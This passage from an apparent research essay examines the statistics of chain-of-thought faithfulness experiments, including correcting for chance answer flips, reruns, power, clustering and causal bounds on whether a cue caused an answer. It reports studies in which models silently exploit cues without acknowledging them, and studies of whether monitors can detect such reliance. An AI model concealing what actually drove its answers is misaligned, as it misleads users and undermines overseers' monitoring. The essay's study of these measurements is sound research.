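The third-option correction attributes 207.5 flips to a cue that did nothing. The rerun correction and the net change both give zero. However, many experiments with correct cues use only questions the model first got wrong, which excludes every possible flip away from the cue. The net change then can't be calculated, and reruns are the only sound way to estimate the chance flips.

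Some researchers still have reasons to use correct cues. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tests whether a monitor can tell that a model relied on a cue, and counts the model as relying on it if its greedy answer changes to the cued one when the cue is added. If the cue named a wrong answer, the model would rarely have given that answer without it, so the monitor could detect reliance by checking whether the answer matched the cue. A correct cue makes the test harder because the model may well have reached the same answer alone. For the same reason, though, it makes the labels less reliable. Any added sentence can tip a greedy answer between two nearly tied options, and if the model was wrong at first, the closest competitor will often be the correct option.

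A low acknowledgment rate for correct cues can also mislead when researchers compare it with a gain in accuracy. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that simple correct cues improved accuracy on reasoning tasks, while the explanations mentioned them less than 10% of the time in many conditions, and concluded that models often exploit such cues silently. The gain is good evidence that the cues helped, because chance flips cancel out in a net change, but it doesn't show that most of the correct answers depended on them. If accuracy rose from 60% to 70%, the cue might have produced only 10 of every 70 correct answers. An acknowledgment rate of 10% among correct answers would then mean that the explanations disclosed about seven of those ten. With larger gains, such as those the study reports on the hardest tasks, the same 10% would indicate much more silent use.

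### The replication on thirty models

A replication of Chen and colleagues' experiment, posted on the online forum LessWrong in 2026, measured how much reruns change a comparison between correct and incorrect cues. It tested ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six open-weight reasoning models. The questions came from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. Each model answered each question without a cue and then once with each of six cues, including a user's opinion, an answer key in a metadata tag and leaked grading code.

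A question counted only if the model's answer without the cue differed from the cued option. Nearly every question met this condition when the cue was incorrect. When the cue was correct, only the questions the model had got wrong did, which for most models was 14 to 63 questions from MMLU and 11 to 83 from GPQA. The estimates for correct cues are therefore much noisier.

Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each explanation both mentioned the cue and depended on it, and the replication then applied Chen and colleagues' correction unchanged. All thirty models had a higher faithfulness rate for incorrect cues than for correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. According to the post, the correction assumes that answer changes unrelated to the cue are spread evenly across the options, but when the cue is correct, they concentrate on the cued answer. The correction therefore misses some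 chance changes. Explanations for these changes don't acknowledge the cue, which lowers the faithfulness rate for correct cues and widens the gap. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models are more open about a cue when it misleads them.

To check this, the replication ran the uncued prompt five times in total on every question that a model had got wrong. It then dropped the questions that the model answered correctly in any run, about 41% of the data. The faithfulness rate for correct cues rose for almost every model, and the median gap fell from 34 points to 19. All thirty models still had a gap in the same direction.

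So as much as 15 of the 34 points may have come from models correcting themselves without help from the cue. The fall does not measure this exactly, because the cue probably had a real effect on some of the dropped questions. The remaining questions are also harder for the model, and its explanations for harder questions may acknowledge cues more or less often for other reasons.

Some chance flips also remain. When the replication reran questions that the models had got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly about 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. These are averages, and the rate surely varies between questions. But if a model answers a question correctly 15% of the time, it has a 44% chance (0.85⁵) of getting it wrong on all of five further attempts, and its answer can still flip by chance when the cue appears. Subtracting the rerun flips would have kept all the questions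 and avoided both problems.

The remaining gap could also depend on how the judge classified the explanations. When the cue is correct, a model can mention it and still give a sound argument for the answer, so it is hard to tell whether the explanation depends on the cue. Counting every mention of the cue as an acknowledgment cut the median gap from 34 points to about 21. The replication made this change separately from the removal of questions, so the two reductions can't be added, but making both changes might leave a gap well below 19 points.

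Setting the temperature to 0, as Chen and colleagues did, probably doesn't solve the problem, according to the post. The Claude interface also doesn't accept temperature 0 when the model uses extended reasoning, and the GPT and Gemini models remained highly variable at that setting.

The evidence that a gap exists is fairly strong, since the gap appears in all thirty models and remains after both checks. Its size is much less certain. An automated research system ran the experiments under a human's direction, and the author estimates about an 85% chance that all the basic conclusions are accurate. Many of the newer models also show users only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out an acknowledgment that the full reasoning contains.

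Repeated runs also removed a substantial share of labels in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), which uses no cues. The study labels pairs of differently phrased questions on which a model's accuracy differs significantly and in the direction of a suspected bias. For the eight models with the fewest such pairs, it increased the number of responses per question from 20 to 100 and applied the same criteria again. On average, 76.5% of the pairs kept their label, which the study reasonably takes as a sign that most of the patterns are stable. But nearly a quarter of the labels disappeared even though each was based on 20 responses per question, while a label from a cue experiment is often based on one response in each condition.

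### How much inconsistency can explain

One way to account for a model's inconsistency is to remove chance flips. Another is to calculate the best score any explanation could achieve given that inconsistency, and compare the measured score with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a test of explanations that doesn't use misleading cues.

Their test asks whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers. A model first answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient with certain characteristics has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then predicts what the first will answer for a similar patient who differs in one or two characteristics. It makes one prediction without seeing the explanation and one after seeing it. The score is

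gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

A gain of 100% means the explanations made the predictions perfect, and 0% means they didn't help. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

A predictor can't be right every time if the first model gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues therefore ran two models repeatedly on all the questions and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always names the model's most common answer:

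| Model | Measured gain | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% |

For Qwen3-32B, the measured gain falls 64.4 points short of 100%, and inconsistency accounts for 22.2 of those points, about a third. For Gemma, it accounts for 9 of 65.1 points, about a seventh. These figures support the conclusion that inconsistency does not cause most of the unfaithfulness Mayne and colleagues measured. Mayne and colleagues also attribute 5% to 15% to inconsistency across the Qwen 3 family. That range appears to be a share of all predictions, since the ideal predictor's gain for Qwen3-32B implies that the predictor would be wrong about 6% of the time.

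The ideal predictor may understate the role of inconsistency because it doesn't need the explanation, whereas real predictors see an explanation of one sampled answer. If the model calls a patient healthy in seven runs out of ten and the sampled answer is one of the other three, the explanation supports a verdict the model usually doesn't give. A predictor who trusts it will probably make mistakes about similar patients, and the test will count those mistakes against the explanation.

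The proportions also can't be applied to cue experiments. Mayne and colleagues score predictions on every question, including the many on which the model is consistent. The faithfulness rate in a cue experiment covers only the questions on which the answer changed, and unstable answers are much more common among these. In the example, the model guesses on 20% of the questions, but those questions account for 37% of the flips to the cue.

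Mayne and colleagues add that a perfectly faithful explanation would include the model's uncertainty, and that they never saw one that did. By that standard, the explanation for a chance flip may still be misleading if it presents a near-guess as a settled conclusion. This is a different fault from hiding a cue's influence, and checking whether the explanation mentions the cue won't show which fault it has.

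## Choosing the number of questions and repeated runs

In the 1,000-question example, the cue adds an average of 60 answers that match it, but a single experiment might find 45 or 75. With fewer questions, chance can hide the effect altogether. The statistical power of an experiment is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for a power of at least 80%, using a test that reports an effect only 5% of the time when there is none.

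### Testing the effect over all questions

McNemar's test suits the paired design because it uses only answers that changed. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe it as the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same items, where it counts the items that only one of them gets right. In a cue experiment, the two counts are the flips to the cue and the flips away from it. If the cue has no effect on any question, a flip is equally likely to go either way, so the counts should be about equal. The statistic is

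(flips to the cue − flips away)² / (flips to the cue + flips away)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Flips to a third option don't enter the calculation.

In the example, the expected counts are 100.5 and 40.5, so the statistic is 60²/141 = 25.5. If the cue did nothing, a value that large would turn up less than once in a million experiments. With only 200 questions of the same kind, the expected counts are 20.1 and 8.1, and the statistic is 5.1. The power is about 63%, so in more than a third of such experiments, chance would push the statistic below the 3.84 threshold and the effect would be missed.

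With only a handful of flips, it is safer to calculate the probability directly, as for coin tosses. Five flips that all go to the cue aren't enough but six are, since five tosses of a fair coin all match 6% of the time and six all match 3% of the time.

The test fails if the experiment keeps only questions whose uncued answer differed from the cued option, because no answer can then switch away from that option. The experimenter can fix this by rerunning the uncued prompt on the same questions and comparing the new answers with the answers to the cued prompt.

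### Differences between questions and variation between runs

The estimate can miss the true effect because the experimenter happened to pick unusually responsive questions, or because the model happened to give unusual answers to them. More runs reduce only the second error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two for benchmark scores. For a cue experiment with n questions and K runs of each question per condition, the same reasoning gives

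variance of the estimated effect = (B + W/K) / n.

B is the variance of the cue effect between questions. W is the variance within questions, the average of a(1 − a) + b(1 − b), where a and b are again the probabilities of the cued answer without and with the cue.

In the example, the cue effect is 0.6 on a tenth of the questions and zero on the rest, so B = 0.1 × 0.6² − 0.06² = 0.032. Each guessing question contributes 0.1875 + 0.1875 = 0.375 to W, and each responsive question contributes 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30. The settled questions contribute nothing, so W = 0.2 × 0.375 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.105.

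The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect. With 200 questions, it falls as follows:

| Runs per condition | Standard error | Power to detect the 6-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.021 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.015 | 98% |
| Unlimited | 0.013 | over 99% |

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions. At 80% power and a 5% level, it becomes

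n = 7.85 × (B + W/K) / (effect)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 coming from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With one run per condition, the example needs 7.85 × 0.137/0.06², or about 300 questions. Halving the effect while B and W stay the same would quadruple that number.

These calculations treat the questions as a sample from a larger population. If the experimenter cares only about these 200 questions, B drops out of the standard error, which is then 0.023 with one run per condition and 0.007 with ten. For a claim about how a model responds to professors' opinions in general, the standard error has to include B.

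### When more questions help more than more runs

If adding questions takes no extra effort, it is best to run each question once per condition. Running 200 questions ten times each in each condition takes 4,000 runs in total and gives a standard error of 0.015. Running 2,000 questions once in each condition also takes 4,000 runs but gives a standard error of 0.008, because every added question reduces both parts of the variance.

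Good questions are often scarce, however. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) derive the best number of runs when each new problem has a price. For a cue experiment, it is

K = √(W/B) × √(cost of a new question / cost of one run in each condition).

In the example, √(W/B) is 1.8. Two runs per condition are about right if a new question costs as much as a pair of runs, and ten are right if it costs about 30 times as much. Sometimes no more questions are available. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198. In Miller's comparison of two models on that number of questions, raising the runs from one to ten lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5.

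Studies disagree about how much repeated runs improve precision. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, and calculated that even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds a larger benefit when comparing pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. Pairing the answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

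The results probably disagree mainly because Zhou and colleagues analyze one model's score, which depends heavily on how many hard problems the benchmark contains. In a paired comparison, much of the effect of difficulty cancels. Cue experiments are also paired comparisons, so Wang's result is the better guide. In the example, unlimited runs would halve the standard error, but the benefit of repeated runs depends on the cue. If a cue always changes the answer on 30% of the questions and never on the others, and the answers are otherwise stable, W is zero and more runs would not reduce the standard error.

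On one coding benchmark, Wang found that variation between runs was larger than differences between questions at temperature 0.8, but smaller at 0.2. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to gain precision, because doing so can turn variation between runs into differences between questions and can also shift the average. If greedy decoding always returned the model's most common answer, adding the cue would take the responsive questions in the example from never matching it to always matching it. The measured effect would be 10 points instead of 6, and B would rise from 0.032 to 0.09.

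An experimenter can't estimate B and W separately from one run per condition. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs. To estimate W, the experimenter puts the observed shares a and b for each question into a(1 − a) + b(1 − b), multiplies the result by K/(K − 1) and averages over the questions. The estimate of B is the variance of the observed differences between conditions, minus W/K.

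The final analysis should average the runs of each question before comparing questions. Treating 200 questions with ten runs per condition as 2,000 independent pairs would give a standard error of 0.008 when the true value is 0.015. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that pooling all runs in their data made intervals about half as wide as they should be for conclusions about new problems.

The number of runs can also differ between questions. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes running every question a few times, then allocating further runs in proportion to the standard deviation of each question's answers. In the example, an ideal allocation would give no further runs to the 700 settled questions and would cut the within-question part of the variance by about 70% for the same total number of runs. In practice, a question can look settled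 after the initial runs when it isn't, because an answer that the model gives 10% of the time will be missing from three runs 73% of the time. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, present their own method of dividing runs between new tasks and repeats. They report that on LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark, it narrowed the confidence intervals by a median of 30.6% compared with uniform random sampling, using the same 1,100 outputs per model configuration.

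### Testing one question

For a single question, there are no other questions to average over, so the precision comes entirely from repeated runs. Dropping B from the earlier formula and solving for the number of runs gives

runs per condition = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)².

If a cue raises the probability of the cued answer from 30% to 40%, detecting the change takes about 350 runs per condition, or 700 in total. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% takes about 90 per condition. For the responsive questions in the example, which go from 10% to 70%, the formula gives seven per condition.

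Seven runs per condition are too few, because the formula treats the observed shares as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation in such a small sample. By exact calculation, Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small samples, has only 44% power with seven runs per condition, 67% with ten and 83% with twelve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, describe Fisher's test as overly conservative. With ten runs per condition, the ordinary chi-squared test for two proportions has 82% power and a false-positive rate below 5%. So for an effect this large, ten runs per condition are enough with the chi-squared test, and twelve with Fisher's.

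Bowyer and colleagues also warn about confidence intervals based on the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (the "CLT" of their title) justifies for large samples. In their simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 observations, and less often with fewer. A normal-approximation interval also shrinks to a single point if every run gives the same result. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which handles small samples better. If a model never picks the cued option in ten uncued runs, the 95% Wilson interval extends from 0% to 28%, so ten runs can't establish that the model would never pick that option without the cue.

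### Testing many questions at once

Suppose an experimenter tests every question in the example separately, with 80% power on the 100 responsive ones. The tests will detect about 80 of them. The 700 settled questions can't produce false positives, because the model never picks the cued option there. But up to 5% of the 200 guessing questions, or about ten, will test positive by chance.

If the cue affected only 10 questions instead of 100, the experimenter would find about 8 of them and still have about 10 false positives. The 5% level limits how often a question without an effect passes the test, but not the share of passing questions that have no effect, which also depends on how many questions the cue affects.

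The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted questions on which the cue had no effect. The experimenter computes a p-value for each question (the probability of a result at least as extreme if the cue had no effect) and ranks the m values from smallest to largest. To keep the rate at 5%, the experimenter finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m and accepts the k questions with the smallest p-values. If 80 of 1,000 questions pass, the cutoff is 0.05 × 80/1,000 = 0.004. Reaching this stricter cutoff with 80% power takes about three-quarters more runs per question than a single test at the 5% level. The 5% rate applies to the accepted questions as a group, so about four of the 80 may be false positives, and the procedure doesn't identify which.

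The questions that pass also tend to show exaggerated effects. If a cue raises the probability from 30% to 40% and the experimenter makes only 20 runs per condition, the observed difference must usually reach about 30 points to be significant. The question will then typically pass only when chance makes the effect look about three times as large as it is.

Card and colleagues simulated a comparison of two models. Only the better model was correct on 6% of items, and only the worse one on 4%. With 500 items, the test had about 25% power, and significant differences averaged 1.9 times the true difference of two points. With 2,000 items, the power was nearly 80% and significant differences averaged 1.1 times the true one. Low power also makes a significant effect more likely to have the wrong sign. An experimenter who uses a significance test to select questions should therefore rerun them and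 estimate the effect from the new runs alone.

### Several cues on one question

Many experiments test several cues on each question. Young's, for example, used six cues on 498 questions, which produced nearly 3,000 pairs of answers. These pairs are not independent, because if the model is unsure about a question, more than one cue is likely to affect its answer. Young also compared all six cued answers to each question with the same uncued answer.

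A quantity called the design effect measures the loss. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gives it as

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation between two observations in the same group. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

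Suppose the questions behave as in the example, and all six cues have the same effect on the same questions. If each comparison has its own uncued run, ρ is B/(B + W), or 0.24, and the design effect is 2.2, so 3,000 pairs give about as much precision as 1,400 independent ones. If the six comparisons share an uncued run, ρ rises to 0.57, and the pairs give as much precision as fewer than 800 independent ones. Real cues overlap less, so their common effects would reduce precision less, but sharing the uncued run would still reduce it.

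The simplest remedy is to average the six results for each question and analyze the averages. The experimenter can instead use clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation among results for the same question. On DROP, a reading benchmark that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering by passage made the standard error three times as large.

When questions come in groups, the number of groups matters too. Qiu drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which creates many variants of each mathematics problem from a template. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 different templates and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. With ten templates, 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to only 85%, because ten templates give little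 information about how much templates differ. Qiu measured accuracy, but a cue experiment built from a few templates would have the same problem.

### When few answers flip

An acknowledgment rate depends on far fewer observations than the number of questions suggests, because only flips count. In the thirty-model replication, most models had just 14 to 63 eligible MMLU questions for correct cues. Suppose half of those questions flip for one cue:

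| Eligible questions | Flips | Acknowledged | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 | 3 | 43% | 16% to 75% |
| 63 | 32 | 13 | 41% | 26% to 58% |

The first interval is too wide to show whether the model usually acknowledges the cue. Combining six cues gives more flips, but from the same 14 questions. Repeated runs have the same limitation, since a few questions may account for many of the events. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) found such concentration in eight chains of thought for each of 367 mathematics problems. In 100 of the 2,936 chains, the model reached a correct answer and then abandoned it, and ten problems accounted for 40% of these cases. Harder questions would give more wrong first answers, and so more questions eligible for correct cues, but probably also more flips by chance.

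Comparing two models takes many more flips. The formula for testing one question also applies, with flips in place of runs. To distinguish acknowledgment rates of 60% and 70%, an experimenter needs about 350 flips from each model. If a tenth of the questions flip, as in the example, each model must answer about 3,500 questions.

Correcting for chance flips adds uncertainty because the number of caused flips is only an estimate. In the example, that estimate is the net change of 60, which has a standard error of about 12 and a 95% interval from 37 to 83. The corrected acknowledgment rate is 52.5% if the cue caused 60 flips, 85% if it caused 37, and 38% if it caused 83. Even 1,000 questions, with one run per condition, can therefore leave it unclear whether the model acknowledges most of the flips the cue caused.

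## Why a rate over many questions does not settle a single case

Suppose an experiment is so large that it has no sampling error. In the 1,000-question example, the experimenter then knows that the cue raises the share of matching answers from exactly 6% to exactly 12%. A person looking at one of those matching answers still can't tell whether the cue caused it, and more questions of the same kind won't help.

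### Two answers, of which one is observed

Statisticians describe the difficulty in terms of potential outcomes. Every run of a question has two potential outcomes, the answer the model would give with the cue in the prompt and the answer it would give without it. The cue made a difference in that run if the two answers differ. But each run happens only once, with or without the cue, so only one of the two answers is observed. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, therefore treats the estimation of causal effects as a problem of missing values. He adds that there is usually no objective way to decide from a single observation whether a treatment caused an outcome. His exception is ballistic evidence that ties a bullet in a victim to a particular gun, though even then the victim might have died of heart failure at the moment of the shot.

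Asking the question again without the cue does not recover the missing answer, because a sampled rerun makes new random choices. What "the same run without the cue" means depends on an assumption about shared randomness, which a later section examines. The arithmetic here needs only that each run has some answer under each condition. There are then four kinds of run:

| Answer with the cue | Answer without the cue | Share of runs |
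|---|---|---|
| Cued option | Another option | c (caused by the cue) |
| Cued option | Cued option | s (same either way) |
| Another option | Cued option | d (deterred by the cue) |
| Another option | Another option | the rest |

A response that gives the cued answer when the cue is present belongs to one of the top two rows. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the probability of necessity (PN), which distinguishes these rows. PN is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both occurred. For a cue, it is the share of cued answers that the model would not have given without the cue, or c/(c + s).

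### Bounds from two percentages

An experiment measures p₁, the probability of the cued answer with the cue, and p₀, its probability without. In terms of the table,

p₁ = c + s and p₀ = s + d.

These two equations have three unknowns, so they limit c and s but don't determine them. Since c + s = p₁, the probability of necessity is 1 − s/p₁, and its bounds depend on how large or small s can be.

The runs counted in s give the cued answer under both conditions, so s cannot exceed p₁ or p₀. Setting it to the smaller of the two gives the lowest possible PN. At the other extreme, s is zero if the runs that give the cued answer with the cue are entirely different from those that give it without. That is impossible when p₁ and p₀ add up to more than 100%, in which case the two sets must overlap by at least p₁ + p₀ − 1. The result is

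max(0, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁).

Tian and Pearl show that no one can narrow these bounds without further data or assumptions.

The upper bound is often 1, which is uninformative, but it can be lower. In the test by Du and colleagues, a small model gave the answer suggested by the cue for 95% of the accounts of personal conduct with the cue and 37% without it. The lower bound is 0.58/0.95, or 0.61, and the upper bound is 0.63/0.95, or 0.66. Leaving sampling error aside, roughly a third of the answers that matched the cue would have matched it anyway. This is about as precise as such a result gets, but it still doesn't determine PN for individual accounts. The model might always have given the suggested answer on 37% of the accounts, with or without the cue, and never have given it on the others without the cue. PN would then be 0 for the first group and 1 for the rest.

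The derivation assumes that the cue's presence has nothing to do with how a run would have turned out. Cue experiments satisfy this because the experimenter decides when to add the cue. Ordinary use may not, and Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit over a drug shows how much that can matter. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, which gives a lower bound on PN of only 0.125. In records of 2,000 patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 of the 1,000 who took it died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who avoided it. The trial's rate of 14 per 1,000 implies that 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The patients who avoided it account for all 28, so the two who took it and died would have lived without it, and their PN is 1.

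People choose whether to tell a chatbot what their professor thinks, and they may do so mainly on questions they find hard. So the bounds from an experiment might not hold for the responses they get.

### What the bounds say about the 1,000 questions

Applied to the example, the formula gives:

| Questions | Cued answers, with the cue | p₀ | p₁ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
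| 200 (guessing) | 50 | 25% | 25% | 0 | 1 |
| 100 (responsive to the cue) | 70 | 10% | 70% | 0.86 | 1 |
| All 1,000 | 120 | 6% | 12% | 0.5 | 1 |

The 700 settled questions don't affect the result because they produce no cued answers. The pooled lower bound of 0.5 is an average over 50 responses from questions with a lower bound of 0 and 70 from questions with a lower bound of 0.86, so no response comes from a question whose lower bound is near 0.5.

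Restricting attention to flips barely helps. Of the 100.5 expected flips to the cue, 37.5 come from the guessing questions and 63 from the responsive ones, so at least 63 × 0.86, or 54, are due to the cue, the same number that the rerun correction gave earlier. That is 54% of all flips, compared with 50% of all cued answers. A different answer in a separate run without the cue is therefore very little evidence about the response being judged. It only makes the question slightly more likely to be a responsive one.

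A group's bounds can even fall entirely outside the pooled bounds. In *Causes of Effects*, Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021) imagine a vaccine trial with equal numbers of participants from two ancestries. They calculate bounds on a related quantity, the share of people who would survive if vaccinated and die if not. The pooled bounds are 10% and 50%, but the bounds are 55% and 75% for people of one ancestry and 0% and 25% for people of the other. The pooled bounds are correct for the average person in the trial, and participants whose ancestry is uncertain can use them, but someone who knows their ancestry should use the bounds for that group.

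The zero for the guessing questions is also consistent with a cue that changes some runs. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) describes a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing to anyone, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%, and the trial can't distinguish these cases. Similarly, a model that chooses the cued option in 25% of runs under both conditions may be ignoring the cue, or the cue may draw some runs to the option and drive equally many away. The bounds of 0 and 1 allow both possibilities and everything in between.

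### Grouping by question, and where to stop

Stratification means calculating the bounds separately for each group and then combining them. Kuroki and Cai (2006), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, define PN within each group (stratum) and show that the combined bounds are at least as narrow as the pooled ones. In the example they are equal because no question responds negatively to the cue. Stratifying can narrow the bounds considerably when effects run in opposite directions.

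Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, give an example that can be restated in terms of cues. On half of the questions, the cue raises the probability of the cued answer from 10% to 40%, and on the other half it lowers it from 80% to 10%. Overall, the probability falls from 45% to 25%, so the pooled lower bound on the share of cued answers that depend on the cue is 0. But with the cue, 1,000 such questions produce 200 cued answers in the first half and 50 in the second. At least 150 of the 200 depend on the cue, because only 50 would be expected without it. The stratified lower bound is therefore 150/250, or 0.6. An experimenter who looked only at the totals would see that the cue makes the cued answer less likely overall, and would miss that most of the cued answers depend on it.

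Grouping by question is an obvious choice for cue experiments because the experimenter can put the same question to the model as often as the budget allows, whereas a doctor cannot treat one patient repeatedly at the same moment. But it brings back the problem of small samples. The lower bound counts positive differences and replaces negative ones with zero, so random variation biases it upwards. For a guessing question with four runs per condition, the estimated effect averages 11.5 points once negative values become zero. The estimated lower bound over the 200 guessing questions would be about 0.46, when the true value is 0. With 100 runs per condition, it would still be about 0.10.

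Zhang and colleagues discuss this difficulty for bounds in general. They suggest using coarser groups that make scientific sense when very fine groups leave many differences close to zero, although coarser groups give wider bounds. Kuroki and Cai also find that adding information can make an estimate less precise. In one of their simulations with 500 subjects, which assumes that the cause never prevents the outcome, grouping by one variable gave an estimate of PN with a variance of 0.0071. Adding a second variable, which was unrelated to the outcome once the first was known, raised the variance to 0.0113.

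Larger samples also don't settle which group a response should be judged by. The response that answered Hohokam to the temple-mound question belongs to many groups: answers to history questions, answers given after a professor's opinion, answers to this question, and answers to this question with the options in this order. Each group has its own p₁ and p₀, and its own correct bounds. The narrowest possible group contains only this run, so it is sensible to use the narrowest group with enough data, which takes the most known facts about the case into account. But the runs in that group may still differ from one another.

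The method does not allow sorting by the explanation itself, for instance by looking only at responses that discuss the professor. Mueller and colleagues require grouping variables that the cause does not affect, and a cue in the prompt can affect every word the model writes afterwards. Without the cue, hardly any explanation would mention a professor, so the group would contain almost no uncued runs from which to estimate p₀.

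### When the lower bound is exact

If the cue never turns a run away from the cued option, d is zero. This is the assumption of monotonicity, which epidemiologists call "no prevention". Then s equals p₀, because every run that gives the cued answer without the cue also gives it with the cue, and

PN = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁.

The lower bound is now the exact value, which is 0 for the guessing questions, 0.86 for the responsive ones and 0.5 for all of them together. In this example, the cue is stipulated to have no effect on the guessing questions. An experimenter who measured 25% in both conditions on a real question would have to assume monotonicity to conclude that the cue had no effect.

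Without the monotonicity assumption, PN is (p₁ − p₀ + d)/p₁, so it rises above the lower bound as the share of deterred runs, d, grows. On a guessing question, if the cue deterred 5% of runs, it would also have to attract 5% to keep the total at 25%, and PN would be 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. If it deterred 25%, the maximum possible, PN would be 1. On a responsive question, at most 10% of runs can be deterred, which raises PN only from 0.86 to 1. Monotonicity therefore matters most where the measured effect is small. Someone can show that the cue probably brought about an answer without assuming monotonicity, but usually needs the assumption to show that it probably didn't.

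Strictly, the assumption is about individual runs, not about whether the model tends to resist the cue. Even if the model has no such tendency, a run that would have reached the cued option by luck might reach a different one when the prompt text changes. Here too, how often that happens depends on how one matches the randomness of the two runs.

### Do models react against cues?

Monotonicity is doubtful for cues. A model might reject an answer that the prompt describes as stolen, or argue against a user who seems too insistent. If a cue lowers the probability of the cued answer on some question by more than chance can explain, it must have steered some runs away from that answer. A rise doesn't show that the cue steered no runs away, since it could have steered many runs toward the answer and a few away from it.

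*SWAY* (2026) offers some evidence of such a fall. It scores how much more a model agrees with a stance when the prompt nudges it towards the stance than when the prompt nudges it away. Across six models and three datasets, the scores were mostly positive. But Claude Haiku had an average of −0.059 on a set of debate questions, and −0.35 for the nudges that expressed the most commitment to the stance. If these averages aren't due to chance, some of Haiku's answers moved against the nudge. Because the score compares two opposite nudges, however, it does not show which of them the model resisted. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) evidently anticipates the same behavior, since its instructions have a separate category for cues that "backfired", but the category doesn't show how often that happens.

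Flips away from the cue would be evidence that it deters the model from an answer only if they outnumbered the flips produced by reruns or placebo insertions. The example contains 40.5 flips away from the cue, even though the cue causes none of them.

Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) come close to providing a suitable test in *Nudgeability*. They gave nine reasoning models questions that the models could either answer directly or pass to a tool, such as a web search. Just before the end of the model's reasoning, they inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", then let the model continue under greedy decoding. The model should be more likely to use the tool after the doubtful sentence than after the confident one. Both continuations start from the same reasoning, which removes much of the variation between ordinary reruns. In all 18 combinations of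 model and task, the models used the tool more often after doubt than after confidence, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points.

The study counts every case where an inserted sentence changed the action from that of the uninterrupted run, in either direction, but does not report separately how many changes went against the sentence. Its other figures allow an estimate. If every flip went the expected way, the number of flips over the two sentences would equal the difference in tool use between them, multiplied by the number of problems. Each opposite flip adds one to the count of flips and takes one away from the net change, so half of the surplus gives the number of opposite flips:

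| Model and task | Problems | Flips | Flips implied by the difference in tool use | Estimated opposite flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, StrategyQA | 989 | 352 | 220 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B, MuSiQue | 921 | 301 | 206 | 47 |
| Qwen3-32B, StrategyQA | 1,000 | 475 | 383 | 46 |
| Gemma4-E4B, StrategyQA | 1,000 | 255 | 258 | about 0 |

The estimates are rough because the two sets of figures cover slightly different problems. In 11 of the 18 combinations, the estimate is below ten. For Qwen3-4B on StrategyQA, it is almost a fifth of all flips, which would be a substantial violation of monotonicity if the sentences caused those flips.

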